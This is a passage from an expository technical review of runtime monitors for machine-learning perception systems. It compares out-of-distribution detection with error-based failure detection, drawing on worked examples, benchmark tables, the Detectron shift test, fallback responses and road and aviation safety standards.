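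The baseline in that study, which scores each point by its largest logit, had an AUROC of 0.909 but an AP of only 0.0097. At the threshold that finds 95% of anomalous points, it also flagged 43.5% of normal points. If one point in 1,000 belonged to an unknown object, only about 0.2% of the points flagged at that threshold would be anomalous.

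## Whether an alarm predicts that the model is wrong

An OOD alarm indicates that an input is unfamiliar, but a user mostly wants to know whether the model's answer is wrong. Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers can each occur without the other. For example, a model that reads road signs may correctly read a stop sign in unfamiliar fog and misread a speed limit sign in an ordinary photograph.

Suppose it processes 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. A detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the familiar ones, regardless of whether the answer is right:

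| Input and answer | Images | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correct | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Familiar, wrong | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Unfamiliar, correct | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar, wrong | 20 | 19 | 1 |

The detector misses only five unfamiliar images, but it accepts 96 of the 120 images that the model misclassifies. Of its 140 alarms, 116 are for images the model classifies correctly. Discarding the flagged images raises accuracy only from 88.0% to 88.8%.

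Real detectors tend to do better than this because in-distribution (ID) images that the model misclassifies often look abnormal too. In tests with CIFAR-10, *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) found that every detector separated OOD images better from correctly classified ID images than from misclassified ones. Some of a detector's false alarms are therefore on images that the model gets wrong.

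### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by how well they detect a model's errors. They define the model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and call the task of rejecting all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. Labelled test data show whether an answer is right, but where the training distribution ends is a matter of choice. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, and no step is obviously the point at which the images become OOD.

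They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known labels to reject every OOD image and accept every ID image. The experiment covered two network designs and 27 OOD datasets, which contained unknown classes, altered images or adversarial attacks. Even with unknown classes, where every answer is wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on ID images. With altered and attacked images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

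The share of a classifier's errors that an OOD detector can catch depends on how common OOD inputs are. If a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and half of all images show unknown classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If one image in 100 shows an unknown class, the detector catches only 14%.

The choice of test also changed which monitor looked best. Among six real monitors, the bounding-box method from *Outside the Box* clearly caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from the OOD results. Guérin and colleagues improved a simple version of the method by leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were correct. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) later adopted the same error-based definition of a good monitor.

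One defence of OOD detection is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck, which is convincing for a single answer but not for a large set. With ten classes, guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so 80.4% accuracy on brightened images shows that the classifier still works on most of them. But an engineer knows that figure only after labelling such images. If nobody has tested the model in some new condition, the engineer can't rely on its next answer there, even if earlier ones were correct, and rejecting its answers may be a sensible precaution.

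The two aims can also be combined. Let u be the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class, and p the probability that the predicted class is right if the input belongs to a known one. Then

P(wrong) = u + (1 − u)(1 − p).

An ambiguous but familiar sign with u = 0.02 and p = 0.6 has a 41% chance of a wrong answer. A less familiar sign with u = 0.3 and p = 0.99 has a 31% chance, although an OOD detector would flag it first. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) concludes that the best strategy must trade off finding misclassified inputs against separating in-distribution inputs from OOD ones.

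### Experiments on failure detection

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods from several research fields on six image collections. They ranked images by confidence and averaged the error rate among accepted images over all possible thresholds. For example, if the predictions for five images, ranked from highest to lowest confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates after accepting one to five images are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the average is about 0.20.

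The table gives this average for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax baseline | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Blur, noise and other alterations | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New kinds of object within known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
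| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

The values in the last two rows are high for every method because even a perfect detector has to accept unknown classes once the threshold is loose enough. For these rows, Jaeger and colleagues left out errors on images of known classes.

The OOD scores have a small advantage, and only when the classes are new. Across the study, no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline over a realistic range of failures. The baseline does need high numerical precision, however. On CIFAR-10, many of the transformer's top probabilities rounded to exactly 1 at the usual 32-bit precision, which erased their ranking. Using 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

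Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random monitor.

### Finding a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues ran a similar comparison on an aviation task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They trained a small object detector to locate the runway in synthetic images of a landing, using 22 runways for training and 2,212 images of 79 others for testing. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or drew a false box.

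One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the system was designed for. An OOD monitor checked the brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges in each image against the training data. A bounding-box monitor checked the network's logits. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images, and the last follows from them:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejected images with errors |
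|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics (OOD) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Bounding boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20% in the last column. The OOD monitor scored only slightly higher, while the bounding-box monitor scored nearly twice the random baseline.

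The results were very different on damaged images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The bounding-box monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images, while the OOD monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. The OOD monitor also rejected nearly every image with the lightest noise, although the network was still right on 68% of those.

Dario and colleagues call this a precautionary principle and consider it acceptable because such damage is rare. They recommend using the OOD monitor to remove clearly abnormal images and the bounding-box monitor for finer decisions on the rest. But they conclude that the combined system rejects too many correct answers for safety-critical use. In the filtering experiment on Indian roads, unfamiliarity was also only a modest predictor of errors.

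### Testing a batch for harmful shift

Batch tests have the same problem, because they can detect a real difference that doesn't matter, such as a difference in the slant of the sixes in MNIST. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) therefore ask whether the training data still determine the answers on the new batch. If other models can fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the batch, we have little reason to trust the original model there.

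Their test, Detectron, starts with the deployed classifier f, its labelled training data and an unlabelled batch of n inputs:

1. Train a new classifier g of the same type to give correct answers on the training data and to disagree with f on the batch. Stop if its accuracy on ID validation data falls by more than 5%.
2. Remove the inputs on which g disagrees with f, then train another classifier to disagree on the remaining ones. Repeat for up to five classifiers.
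3. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed with f.
4. Repeat the whole process with 100 batches of n held-out ID inputs.
5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of the disagreement on the ID batches.

For N classes, the loss that encourages disagreement on an input x is

−(1/(N − 1)) Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f(x).

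With three classes, this loss is smallest when g gives a probability of 0.5 to each class that f did not choose. Training multiplies it by 1/(n + 1) and adds it to the usual loss on the training data. For a batch of 20, the weight is 1/21, so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right.

The classifiers train on the same inputs that the test then counts, so they will disagree on some of them even without a shift. Step 4 measures how much of this disagreement to expect. Splitting the batch would avoid the problem but leave too few inputs in each half.

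Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts that had clearly reduced accuracy: CIFAR-10.1 photographs, tissue slides from different hospitals and heart-disease records from different countries. The table gives the power at the 0.05 level with 10, 20 and 50 inputs. Detectron's figures are for a version that compares the entropy of the classifiers' average predictions instead of counting disagreements.

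| Data | Detectron | Best other test at each size | KS tests on softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35%, 56%, 92% | 33%, 52%, 74% | 7%, 5%, 12% |
| Tissue slides | 97%, 100%, 100% | 42%, 62%, 89% | 16%, 38%, 87% |
| Heart disease | 45%, 88%, 100% | 15%, 51%, 98% | 13%, 22%, 46% |

Each figure comes from 100 batches and has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the small advantages on CIFAR-10.1 with 10 and 20 inputs could be due to chance. The advantage with ten tissue slides is far too large to be explained by chance. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, still described Detectron as the strongest method for fewer than 100 inputs.

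These results show that Detectron is sensitive to harmful shifts, but not that it ignores harmless ones. Disagreement is also only indirect evidence of error, because f may be right where the other classifiers are wrong. On CIFAR-10.1, however, f tended to misclassify the inputs that the classifiers disagreed on early. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test may miss harmful shifts if the original type of model is poorly suited to the task. The test also requires training several models for each batch, which is easier to justify for a weekly hospital audit than for a moving car.

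### Estimating the loss of accuracy

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which also measures disagreement between models and is designed to avoid false alarms on shifts that do not reduce performance. Its false-alarm rate on such shifts was low in tests on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data. *Suitability Filter* (2025) instead tests whether accuracy on unlabelled data has fallen below accuracy on a labelled test set.

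If the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, the change in accuracy is

E_old[(q(x)/p(x) − 1) a(x)],

where p and q are the old and new input densities and a(x) is the probability that the model is right on x. Suppose a sign reader is right on 95% of daylight images and 60% of dusk images. With 20% dusk images its accuracy is 88%. If the share rises to 40%, accuracy falls to 81%, but if it drops to 5%, accuracy rises to 93%. A two-sample test could detect either change without indicating its direction. *When to Trust a PFN* uses a density-ratio formula of this kind to separate harmful from harmless change, and its monitor combines an estimate of the accuracy gap with a separate check that a shift has occurred.

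Such a calculation needs labelled examples of every condition that has become more common. If the new images show snow and the labelled data contain none, those data can't show how accurate the model is in snow.

The cause of a shift matters too. If a hospital's records suddenly contain many patients aged zero, the hospital may have opened a maternity ward, or its software may be recording missing ages as zero. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both kinds of change on labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much repairing the data would help. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

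### What a system can do after an alarm

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the possible responses to an alarm. A system can switch to a simpler controller, but few simple controllers can drive a car without the now suspect camera network. The usual alternatives are handing control to a human or braking. A human may not react in time, and an emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash.

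Other responses are meant to produce a better answer. A car can use a backup sensor, remove haze from the image or examine one area at higher resolution. It can also give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when the network can't distinguish "car" from "truck". These measures suit faults and bad weather better than unknown classes, because even a clear image of an unknown class has no correct label among the network's outputs.

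A second sensor can also check the model's answer. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that the true answer is unavailable during operation, so a monitor must look for errors indirectly. It can compare sensors, check outputs against physical laws or check whether objects appear and vanish between frames. Checks that compare several frames delay the alarm, as windows do.

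The available response determines how certain an alarm needs to be. If the fallback prevents the harm, using it is worthwhile when

P(wrong) > cost of the fallback / cost of the error.

Suppose a self-driving car incurs a loss of 100 units when it acts on a wrong answer. If its fallback is to consult a backup sensor, at a loss of 1, it should do so whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1%. If its fallback is to brake hard, at a loss of 30, it should do so only above 30%. The same score can therefore need a different threshold for each fallback.

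The response also determines which errors matter. In an example from the survey, an emergency system stops for a pedestrian but only slows slightly for a moving vehicle. Mistaking a pedestrian for a car could therefore be fatal, while mistaking a car for a truck would not change what the system does. Most of the experiments above ignore this difference and count each mistake as one error.

Alarms about a whole stream call for slower measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user could respond to an alarm from their risk monitor by stopping the deployment and retraining the model. Hodge and colleagues add that the OOD detector may also need retraining, and that the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, may need updating. Storing flagged images for people to label helps with both, and is valuable even when the alarm was false. Ginsberg and colleagues caution that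 withdrawing a model from an unfamiliar hospital can leave its patients with worse care, so an alarm shouldn't replace collecting more varied data.

### Safety standards

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes two complementary documents for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken component. ISO/PAS 21448, a preliminary specification from 2019, covers hazards that arise when the intended function is inadequate, such as an object detector misclassifying something. The specification became a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022.

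The 2019 specification classifies situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe, and sets out a process for reducing both unsafe groups. Henriksson and colleagues argue that this process should lead to a requirement for an OOD monitor on camera networks, though this is their interpretation and they quote no such rule from the document.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in 2024. According to Dario and colleagues, it defines an operational design domain, the conditions in which a machine-learning component is designed to work, and supports monitoring for OOD data. Checking the data can catch errors that checking those conditions misses. In the runway experiment, the monitor of position and angle caught errors on 4.6% of images and rejected correct answers on 15.9%. Adding the OOD monitor raised these figures to 7.4% and 27.5%.
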